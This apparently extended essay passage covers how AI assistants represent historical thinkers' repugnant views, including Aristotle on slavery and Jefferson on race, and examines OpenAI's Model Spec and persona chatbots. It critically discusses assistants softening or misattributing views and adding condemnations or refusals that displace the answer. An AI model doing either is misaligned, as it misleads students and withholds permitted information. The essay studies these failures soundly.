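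Sobel later defended a role for idealising in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), where he compares it to a careful test of ice cream in which the tasters clear their palates and someone varies the order of the flavours. These precautions help the tasters learn what each flavour is really like, but they don't replace a taster with somebody who has different tastes. The same limit is sensible for Aristotle. An assistant that corrects his information is still working with his values, but it loses its claim to speak for him as it begins to change them.

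### Aristotle with his facts corrected

Suppose Aristotle kept his other views but learned that the Thracians and Phrygians whom Greeks enslaved could plan and deliberate as well as their masters. We can conclude at least, with fair confidence, that they would not be slaves by nature under his own definition. The slavery around him would then rest only on law and force, without the justification he gave for it.

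It doesn't follow that he would have opposed slavery. Bernard Williams, in *Shame and Necessity* (1993), argues that most Greeks did not think slavery was just. They thought their society could not work without it, and they regarded becoming a slave as terrible luck. According to *A moral test*, a blog post on the book, they hoped this fate would never befall them or their relatives and otherwise ignored the problem. The post quotes a line by the comic poet Philemon, which says that nobody was ever born a slave by nature and that chance enslaves the body. A Greek could therefore deny natural slavery in public while the institution continued around him.

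According to Williams, Aristotle was unusual because he tried to show that slavery was just, which required there to be people whom it suited. *Women and the ancient Greeks*, from the same blog, quotes Williams's summary of the argument, that society needs a division of roles and "nature provides the casting". If Aristotle had learned that nature does not suit anyone to slavery, he could still have believed that society needed slaves. He might then have decided that slavery was wrong, or he might equally have joined his contemporaries in thinking it unjust but unavoidable.

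Aristotle's belief that slaves were necessary was also partly a factual one. His remark that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave on their own is probably the best textual support for saying that he could have given slavery up. But nobody in his century could have shown him such a shuttle, so correcting this belief would mean telling him about the modern world as well as the truth about Thracians. When power looms arrived, they raised the demand for cotton, much of which enslaved people grew.

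Correcting a belief also changes little if the belief was a rationalisation. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve hurts people. If someone proved Steve harmless, Fred might find another reason. Aristotle had evidence that slaves could reason. A generation before he wrote, Pasion, a former slave, had become a citizen and one of the richest bankers in Athens. If Aristotle believed in natural slaves because he wanted slavery to be just, better evidence about Thracians might not have changed his mind.

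### Aristotle made consistent as well

Several of Aristotle's remarks fit badly with his doctrine, and a consistent Aristotle would have to do something about them.

- In Book VII of the *Politics* he says that it is better to hold out freedom to all slaves as a reward, and promises an explanation that he never gives. If slavery is good for natural slaves, freedom is an odd reward.
- In the same book he calls the peoples of Asia intelligent and skilled but lacking in spirit, and says that this is why they live in subjection. But a natural slave is supposed to lack reason, not spirit.
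- In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be as a human being, because there seems to be some justice between any human being and everyone who can share in law and agreement.

The last remark matters most once we correct Aristotle's factual errors. If enslaved people can share in law and agreement, justice applies to them, and his own views give him a reason to object to treating them as living tools. An assistant could use this passage to make a respectable case that he *should* have condemned slavery.

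It is harder to say whether he *would* have done so, because an inconsistency shows that he must give up some belief but not which one. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Giovanni, who believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ morally. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third belief. Someone else with the same beliefs might instead stop buying suits. Aristotle could likewise have withdrawn the promise of freedom, or decided that the justice he had in mind was very thin.

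Carlsmith also warns that the order in which someone meets new ideas may change what he ends up believing. An Aristotle who first reads a slave's account of his life may reach a different view from one who first reads a clever defence of slavery. Reflective equilibrium does not remove this problem, since it does not settle how much weight to give a cherished judgement against a tidy principle.

Aristotle's belief that the better should rule the worse runs through his account of the soul, the household and the city, so he would probably have kept it even after correcting many inconsistencies in his views. He could consistently have favored a city that enslaves nobody but still reserves political power for people with the leisure to acquire virtue. He already held that the best city would not make a craftsman a citizen. He would then have given up slavery without coming to believe in equality,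 and a modern reader might still object to his views almost as strongly.

### Aristotle given present-day premises

Now suppose that someone also gives Aristotle the belief that every human being has an equal claim to freedom. It follows immediately that he would reject slavery, but the argument uses nothing from the *Politics* and would work just as well for any other slaveholder.

Running the same procedure in the other direction shows what is wrong with it. If we gave a modern reader a slaveholder's premises, she would defend slavery "on reflection", but nobody would conclude that she really supports it. Removing Aristotle's belief that worth depends on virtue changes his ethics, not just his opinion of slavery.

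The altered Aristotle's approval of the change doesn't help show that the real Aristotle would have changed his mind. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as "seeing the light". Almost any process can produce a person who endorses it, so Carlsmith considers this kind of approval too easy to produce to count for much.

This extrapolation is harmless when the assistant states its premise. "If Aristotle had believed in human equality, he would have opposed slavery" is true but uninformative. If the assistant omits the condition and attributes the conclusion to Aristotle's own reflection, it substitutes another view for his. Phrases such as "with greater empathy" or "free of the prejudices of his time" often imply the missing premise without stating it. Carlsmith asks why an idealised person should have more empathy, or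 should decide when calm rather than impassioned, and answers that the facts alone don't settle this. "With modern knowledge" is especially ambiguous, because it can mean knowing more about Thracians or having come to share our values.

Shemmer imagines a person whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and who wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks the actual person would be unreasonable to follow. Better information would similarly have permitted Aristotle to come to believe in equality. To say that he *would* have done so, an assistant has to show that something in his own thought required it.

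Harmlessness training may push assistants towards the unlabelled version, since it sounds kind and a rater has no passage to check it against.

### Asking Aristotle, Calhoun and Gregory of Nyssa

To check whether an extrapolation comes from the thinker or from the assistant, researchers can ask simulations of several thinkers with different premises the same question about slavery and see whether the answers differ accordingly. No published study seems to have done this.

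John C. Calhoun and Gregory of Nyssa would make good comparisons with Aristotle. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the US Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". He argued that in every wealthy society one part of the community had lived on the labour of another, and that enslaved people were better looked after than Europe's poor. He knew the principle that all men are created equal and rejected it.

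Calhoun also left evidence of how he responded to correction. In 1844, as secretary of state, he defended slavery with figures from the 1840 census that seemed to show far more insanity among free black people in the North than among slaves in the South. The physician Edward Jarvis had already shown that the figures were badly wrong, since the census recorded insane black residents in some towns that had no black residents. According to John Quincy Adams's diary, Calhoun replied that there were so many errors that they balanced one another out.

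Gregory, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slaveholding in a sermon on Ecclesiastes. He argued that God made human beings in his own image, gave them freedom, and set them to rule over animals, not each other, so no price could be enough to buy a person. Someone in antiquity could therefore reach this verdict, but Gregory reached it through a theology that Aristotle did not have.

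Researchers would give each simulation one correction at a time and ask for its verdict and reasons. The table shows the response that each man's recorded arguments suggest.

| Correction | Aristotle | Calhoun | Gregory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people reason as well as their masters | Loses his case that they are slaves by nature | Loses his claim of black inferiority but keeps his argument about labour | Still condemns slavery |
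| A society can prosper without slaves | Loses the household's need for living tools | Little change, since he knew of free societies and thought slaves better cared for | Still condemns slavery |
| Eels have parents | No change | No change | No change |

Correcting Aristotle's mistake about eels serves as a control, because that mistake has no bearing on slavery. If a simulated Aristotle stops defending slavery after this correction, the corrections relevant to slavery are not producing the change of mind.

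The reasons need checking as well as the verdicts. Scholars could receive 30 answers, ten from each simulation, with the names and dates removed, and try to identify the thinker from the argument. Random guessing would get about ten right, and 16 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. If the answers from all three simulations rest on the inherent dignity of every person and the scholars cannot tell them apart, the answers probably reflect the assistant more than the thinkers. This would be a failure even for Gregory, whose verdict is correct, because condemning slavery in the language of human rights, without ever mentioning God, replaces his reasons with different ones.

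### What if ideal reflection really does converge?

A defender of the agreeable answer can reply that the three simulations agree because slavery is wrong, and anyone who reflected well enough would see it. Smith's theory leads him to expect this kind of agreement. Yudkowsky allows for it but doesn't assume it, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of his view, relies only on what most extrapolated people would predictably want in common. Carlsmith thinks that convergence is possible and that, even without it, most of a person's idealised selves might tend towards the same view. But he also finds it plausible that a perfectly coherent person could want to maximise suffering. Sobel argued against Smith's kind of convergence in a separate 1999 paper.

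Even if the defender is right, "Aristotle would have rejected slavery" is mostly a claim about slavery. In an example Sobel quotes, David Enoch points out that charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show, whatever it happens to read. If ideal reflection is like that, it leads everyone to the truth, and the claim about Aristotle is true in the same way as "Calhoun would have rejected slavery" and "Himmler would have rejected genocide". The claim therefore teaches a student nothing about how near Aristotle came to the truth. An assistant that believes slavery is wrong for everyone can say so in its own voice.

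The two explanations also predict different results, so researchers could try to separate them.

If the thinkers really would have come to the same view, they should start from different premises and reach it by different routes. Aristotle might reach it through his remark about justice between human beings, and Calhoun, if he reached it at all, only after a long argument about labour and order. An assistant that is presenting its own view as theirs is more likely to give all three the same short speech.

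Researchers could also ask the simulated thinkers about subjects on which thoughtful people still disagree, such as the death penalty or eating meat. If they all end up with the assistant's usual opinion on these too, reflection is an unlikely explanation. Running the test on assistants from different companies would also help. If one company's Aristotle comes to oppose the death penalty on reflection and another's comes to support it, each probably got its view from the model.

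The hardest test would use thinkers who changed their minds. A model trained only on period texts from before the change could read a thinker's early works and predict his later views. Researchers would also have to include thinkers who never changed, because otherwise a model that always predicted moral improvement would score perfectly. The test should include both Kant, who had turned against colonial conquest by 1795, and Calhoun, who died in 1850 still defending slavery.

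Success would show that the model can predict how people changed their minds within their own lifetimes. Some doubt would still remain, because ideal reflection goes further than any lifetime and nobody can observe its result.

### What an honest extrapolation states

An honest extrapolation gives the recorded view first, so that the reader knows what is being changed. It then says which changes it assumes, and keeps new facts apart from new values. It also says how confident the assistant is in each step, since the confidence usually falls along the way. For Aristotle, an assistant might write:

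"Aristotle defended slavery in the *Politics*, and nothing he wrote shows that he changed his mind. His defence depends on the claim that some people cannot reason for themselves. I'm fairly confident that his argument would no longer have justified Greek slavery if he had accepted that the people Greeks enslaved could reason as well as he could. I'm much less sure that he would have wanted slavery abolished, because many Greeks thought it necessary whether or not it was just. I see no good evidence that he would have come to believe in human equality."

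This wording is longer than "he would surely reject it today", but it commits the assistant to less. "Surely" is the least supported word in that sentence, because Aristotle's own premises only partly support rejecting the view.

Many thinkers left only a few lines on a subject, or held premises that support different conclusions. In these cases, an assistant can say that nobody knows what the thinker would have concluded. Yudkowsky similarly wanted his imagined AI to stop and call a programmer, rather than guess, when an extrapolation became too chaotic.

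## How should an assistant answer?

For most questions about a thinker's repugnant views, an assistant should report the view in the third person, quote a few of the thinker's words, and name the work they come from. If it leaves something out, it should say so. At least one large developer's published rules allow such an answer, though they give less guidance on impersonation.

### One developer's written rules

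OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT. Each rule has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but an app's developer or a user can change many of the rules below it. Even a hint can override a guideline, the lowest level, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, but OpenAI also calls it partly a target. The rules are therefore evidence of what the company wants, and ChatGPT may behave differently. This edition of the Model Spec dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later updates, which mostly concern teenagers and questions that contain a false premise. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on hateful or historical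 material.

A root rule forbids hateful content about protected groups, including slurs and language that demeans or dehumanises them. It makes an exception when the assistant depicts such content objectively for critical, analytical or educational purposes, without endorsing or legitimising it. An attributed report of Thomas Jefferson's suspicion that black people were inferior fits this exception. Another root rule, on violent extremism, permits factual discussion in historical analysis, which would cover Himmler's speech at Posen.

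Several rules weigh against softening a thinker's views. The assistant must not steer users by concealing relevant facts or leaving out certain viewpoints, and it must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. In one worked example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation and also rejects a fluent answer that praises the square's cultural significance without mentioning the 1989 massacre. That answer would mislead a student in the same way as the claim that Aristotle reluctantly accepted slavery.

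The rules also favour telling users when an answer leaves something out. If a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment counts as misleading the user. By the same reasoning, if a school app bars racist quotations, the assistant should tell the student that it has left them out.

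In a passage about protecting confidential information, OpenAI ranks a good answer best, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, and an outright lie. The same order suits a question about Jefferson. The rules sometimes let the assistant answer as if it didn't know real secrets or dangerous instructions, but Jefferson's remarks have been in print since the 1780s, so it has no reason to pretend not to know them.

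The assistant may also argue for positions it doesn't share. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer notes that his regime killed millions and then makes the argument.

### Where the rules leave room for softening

Attribution and a date don't always satisfy OpenAI's rules. In another example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves an answer that labels the slogan as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, but rejects one that quotes the same slogan, dates it to the 1930s and says it was common at the time.

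The rejected answer also ignores half of the question, so the example doesn't show how an assistant should answer a user who asks only what somebody believed. A cautious model could learn from it that every statement of a repugnant view needs criticism beside it, and that a vague statement is safer than a plain one.

The rules on impersonation conflict. The assistant should play a role without imposing an objective point of view on it, but the exception for hateful material requires one. A simulated Jefferson who gives his opinion of black people in the first person doesn't obviously have an objective point of view. An assistant that tries to obey both rules might play Jefferson without his worst opinions. The rules on accuracy may not prevent this, since they let the assistant say untrue things in role-play, where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth. But a student who interviews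 a simulated Jefferson expects to learn what he thought.

The rule against omission also has a gap, because it covers only deliberate withholding. A model that has become more likely to give mild answers because raters marked down harsh ones may not be withholding anything deliberately. A separate rule requires factual claims to be correct, regardless of what causes an error. A softened answer violates that rule, but someone has to compare it with the original text to detect the violation.

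Honesty is also a default that developers can override with explicit instructions. The maker of a history app could tell the model to keep Jefferson agreeable, and the app's users might never find out. The company's separate usage policies forbid some forms of deception, but the company has to find the app before it can enforce them.

If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the assistant should say clearly that slavery is wrong. "What did Aristotle think of slavery?" is a factual question, so this rule doesn't call for a condemnation, but a model could easily answer it as if the user had asked for a moral verdict.

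### Five answers about Jefferson

Suppose a user asks, "What did Thomas Jefferson think about race?" Each reply in the table draws on his *Notes on the State of Virginia*.

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Attributed report | "In the early 1780s Jefferson suspected that black people were inferior to white people in body and mind. He thought slavery wrong, and wanted Virginia to free its slaves and settle them elsewhere." |
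| Report with a quotation and its source | "In Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson suggested, 'as a suspicion only', that black people were 'inferior to the whites in the endowments both of body and mind'. He proposed freeing Virginia's slaves and settling them elsewhere. In Query XVIII he condemned slavery." |
| Impersonation inside a stated frame | "This is a simulation of Jefferson in the 1780s. I suspect, though I cannot prove it, that the blacks are inferior to us in body and mind. Yet I tremble when I think of God's justice, and I would free them and settle them far from here." |
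| Impersonation with remarks from outside the role | The same speech, then: "Stepping out of the role: the suspicion comes from Query XIV of the *Notes*, and the fear of God's justice from Query XVIII. Benjamin Banneker, a black mathematician, challenged Jefferson over prejudice and slavery in a letter of 1791." |
| Open refusal with a pointer | "I won't set out Jefferson's views on race here. You can read them in Query XIV of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, and his views on slavery in Query XVIII." |

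The attributed report gets the content, strength and date of Jefferson's view right in two sentences. It omits his reasons, which the user can ask for. He argued that Roman slaves had produced poets and philosophers under harsher conditions, and concluded that nature had made the difference. The report may still hurt a black reader, but it doesn't address her or invite her to agree. Its main weakness is that it doesn't name the book, so she has to trust the assistant or find the passage herself.

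Adding a quotation and its source removes that weakness. A reader can search an online copy of the *Notes* for the quoted words in less than a minute. The quotation also shows how confident Jefferson was in the claim. He called it a "suspicion", which a paraphrase might turn into a certainty or a passing doubt.

Language models sometimes invent quotations, so the software should check each one against a stored copy of the text. A genuine quotation can also mislead. An answer that quoted only Query XVIII would pass this check but leave out half of Jefferson's view.

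In the framed impersonation, the content is about right, but the user can't tell which words are Jefferson's. He did write that he trembled, but the assistant invented "far from here". The frame appears once, so after ten more exchanges the user sees only a character saying "I". If she then asks the character about black Americans today, the assistant will probably make up an opinion for him. The character's "us" may also exclude her.

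Jefferson also changed what he said to suit his audience. In 1809 he told Henri Grégoire, a French clergyman who had sent him a book about black writers, that he would be glad to see his doubts refuted. Later that year he told his friend Joel Barlow that he had given Grégoire "a very soft answer", and he belittled Grégoire's evidence. A simulated Jefferson who speaks tactfully to a black student might therefore be true to his manners but mislead her about his opinions. A report can describe both letters so that she can compare them.

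An assistant playing a historical thinker can step out of the role to name the sources that the speech leaves out, or to bring in a critic such as Banneker. These remarks work best next to the sentence they explain, where someone sharing a screenshot is less likely to cut them off. But an invented sentence stays uncorrected if the assistant's remarks don't address it, as SchoolAI's revised Anne Frank chatbot showed. If most of the speech needs correcting, the assistant might as well report the thinker's views directly.

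The refusal contains nothing false and gives a propagandist nothing new. It also points the student to exactly where to look, which makes it far more useful than a bare apology. But she still has to work through a long chapter of eighteenth-century prose on her own, which the assistant could have spared her with little risk. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid a subject just because it is sensitive, and Jefferson's views on race are an ordinary topic in American history lessons.

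The report with a quotation is the best default of the five because it gives a complete answer and lets the reader check the most important part. The shorter report will do if she wants only a sentence or two. If she asks to speak with Jefferson, the assistant can play him and add remarks from outside the role, but it shouldn't impersonate him unless she asks.

### What a caveat should add

An assistant can expand a caveat into a condemnation that replaces the statement of the thinker's views. For example, it might answer the same question this way: "Jefferson's views on race were harmful and have no place in the modern world. He wrote famous words about equality, but he enslaved people and held racist beliefs. We should examine his legacy critically." Most readers would accept every sentence, but none would learn what Jefferson believed about race, how firmly he believed it or where he wrote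 it.

OpenAI's example about Stalin shows the same difference. The approved answer and the rejected refusal both mention the millions who died under him, but only the approved answer also gives the argument the user requested.

A simple way to judge a caveat is to delete it and see what the reader loses. Without the sentence about Banneker, she wouldn't learn that a black contemporary challenged Jefferson directly. Without "there is no evidence for this claim", she wouldn't have an answer to the obvious next question, whether Jefferson was right. An adult reader loses very little without "these views are unacceptable today", because she almost certainly knew it.

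Whether context is useful also depends on who is asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in the United States asks whether Black lives matter and then whether all lives matter. The assistant says yes both times, and adds that people who rejected the premise of the first phrase have used the second. When another user asks whether all lives matter in Korean and without that background, the assistant just says yes. An assistant can treat notes on historical figures similarly, for example by leaving out a reminder that Jefferson had black critics when the user has just asked for a list of them.

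The rules seem inconsistent about condemnation. They require critical framing around the "parasites" slogan, but elsewhere the assistant must avoid blanket condemnation and may explain that a theory has no factual support. An assistant can satisfy both requirements by criticising the claim instead of denouncing the person. For example, "Jefferson offered no sound evidence that black people reasoned less well" is critical and gives the reader a point she can use in an argument.

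The assistant should sometimes state a moral judgement plainly, too. If the user asks whether Jefferson was right, the assistant should answer no. If she seems drawn towards a violent movement, OpenAI wants the assistant to describe the ideology as harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing her. After a long impersonation, a sentence in the assistant's own voice also makes clear that the role has ended.

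If the assistant states the thinker's view before commenting on it, a reader who stops early will still have read the answer. Opening with a condemnation delays the answer, and a reader who expects assistants to be evasive may give up before reaching it.

Some commercial evidence suggests that users dislike unnecessary caveats. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to reduce caveats and other phrasing that interrupted the conversation, and said the change reflected users' feedback. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't single out historical or moral subjects. Users may also dislike a caveat that improves their understanding, or enjoy a softened answer.

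A developer could measure understanding by giving one group of readers the quoted report on Jefferson alone and another group the same report with a condemnation. A day later, the developer would ask both groups what Jefferson believed and whether they thought the assistant agreed with him. If the condemnation made no difference to either answer, the developer could drop it. If it helped readers see that the assistant was only reporting, a shorter version might work as well.

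### Grounding a persona in sources

Some users will still want to talk to a character, and a developer might hope to prevent invented regrets by supplying it with facts. In the summer of 2024, a doctoral researcher built a chatbot that impersonated Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star who co-invented a frequency-hopping method for radio. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model, and ran for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. Visitors talked to the simulated Lamarr in a scene set in a Hollywood café in 1951, five minutes before a press conference.

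The researcher wrote 64 instructions covering Lamarr's life, inventions, tone and actual remarks, and told the model to keep its replies short and show no knowledge of events after 1951. The replies were thinly grounded because the researcher gave the model no archive or collection of documents to consult. The available sources were also flawed. A ghostwriter wrote Lamarr's autobiography, and she disowned it.

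The instructions did some good. The chatbot talked about her invention as well as her films, and it repeated her real remark that people's brains are more interesting than their looks. Visitors liked it, especially those with little experience of chatbots.

The chatbot also ignored or blurred facts that the researcher had given it. It listed *Ecstasy*, the film that made Lamarr notorious, among her successes of the 1940s, although the instructions dated it to 1933. The researcher had also instructed it to mention that her parents opposed her first marriage because her husband, the arms manufacturer Friedrich Mandl, had connections to Mussolini and Hitler. The chatbot referred only to "a difficult marriage" and avoided mentioning antisemitism and Nazism unless a user asked very precisely. Lamarr was born to Jewish parents in Vienna, but when asked about her heritage, the chatbot described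 it as "one of culture and resilience".

As with the Anne Frank chatbot, the main fault was leaving out history. The researcher partly blames the polished, optimistic style that the model had learned to favour. That style may explain the vague replies, but harmlessness training wouldn't explain the wrong date for a film. A small model trying to follow 64 instructions in short replies could easily drop some. The evidence is also limited to a few replies from one prototype, built on a model that developers have since improved on. Still, those replies show that putting a fact in the instructions doesn't guarantee that the character will use it.

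A stronger design would keep the thinker's texts in a searchable store. When a user asked Jefferson about race, a program would find the relevant passages and give them to the model, which would answer from them and cite a source for each claim. The program could then check every quotation letter by letter. For paraphrases, a person or another model would need to check whether the passage supports the claim.

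The search could still soften the answer if it found Query XVIII but missed Query XIV. For well-known subjects, a scholar could prevent this by listing the passages that the program must retrieve together. The scholar's choices would shape the answer, so the app should publish the list.

The researcher suggests that a better Lamarr chatbot would guide users through Lamarr's letters, patents and press clippings and be open about its limits. A Jefferson chatbot of this kind would come close to the report with a quotation, but would also link to the documents.

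### Defaults for children and for researchers

A company that builds a product for children knows its audience, so it can choose shorter answers, milder vocabulary and less detail about violence. A reply for a ten-year-old might be: "Thomas Jefferson thought that black people were probably not as clever as white people. He was wrong. He wrote that slavery was wicked, but he kept hundreds of people as slaves."

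The word "probably" avoids presenting Jefferson's suspicion as a certainty. Most adults already know he was wrong, but a child may need to hear it, particularly from a source that seems to know everything. The reply omits Query XIV and the plan to settle freed people elsewhere, but a child can learn about both later without having to unlearn anything.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's summary, the assistant should treat teenagers respectfully and transparently, and refuse violent or sexualised immersive role-play. This could rule out a simulated Himmler describing the camps, but it doesn't clearly cover a courteous Jefferson explaining why he thinks black people inferior. A 13-year-old could find that impersonation more upsetting than a report of Jefferson's views. A school product should therefore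 leave such impersonations off unless a teacher turns one on for a lesson. It can still report what these men believed, and it should tell pupils when it has left out violent details.

A researcher studying Hume's footnote wants the exact wording of the 1753 and 1777 versions, and one studying Kant wants to know whether a sentence comes from an essay or a student's lecture notes. A research tool should quote offensive words when they matter to the question, describe scholarly disputes, and leave out condemnation unless the user asks for it.

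Under one root rule, OpenAI allows its models to translate, summarise or classify text that a user, such as a historian, provides, even if the result would normally break the rules on sensitive content, because she already has the material. The models should also make only the changes she asks for, so a translation that tones down a racist pamphlet breaks the rules. If a page is missing from her copy, the assistant may translate the surviving pages but may not invent the missing one. An invented page would be new propaganda and would have no value as evidence.

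A company that makes both products has to train or instruct its models differently for each. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and scores the assistant's last reply under that policy. A company could then change the policy without building a new reward model, though it would still have to train the assistant on the new scores.

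To teach the reward model about strictness, Jiang and colleagues divided each category of harm into narrower kinds and ranked them by severity. A language model then wrote policies that banned only the worst kind, the worst two, and so on. Some policies banned things they were supposed to allow, and the researchers suggest that the language model's own cautious training may be one reason. They therefore kept a pair of policies only if they were 95 per cent confident that the stricter one flagged more than 95 per cent of what the milder one flagged. If the milder policy flagged 100 conversations, the stricter one had to flag at least 99 of them.

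On two benchmarks with varying policies, the finished model scored 94.6 and 75.8 per cent on F1, a measure lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. The lower score suggests a company should test each new policy before relying on it. Neither benchmark was about historical figures.

Such a reward model could let a research tool quote Jefferson at length and keep a children's app's answers brief. But because it scores safety, a softened account of Jefferson would pass just as easily however strict the policy. The company would need a separate check on accuracy, which should be equally strict for the ten-year-old and the historian.
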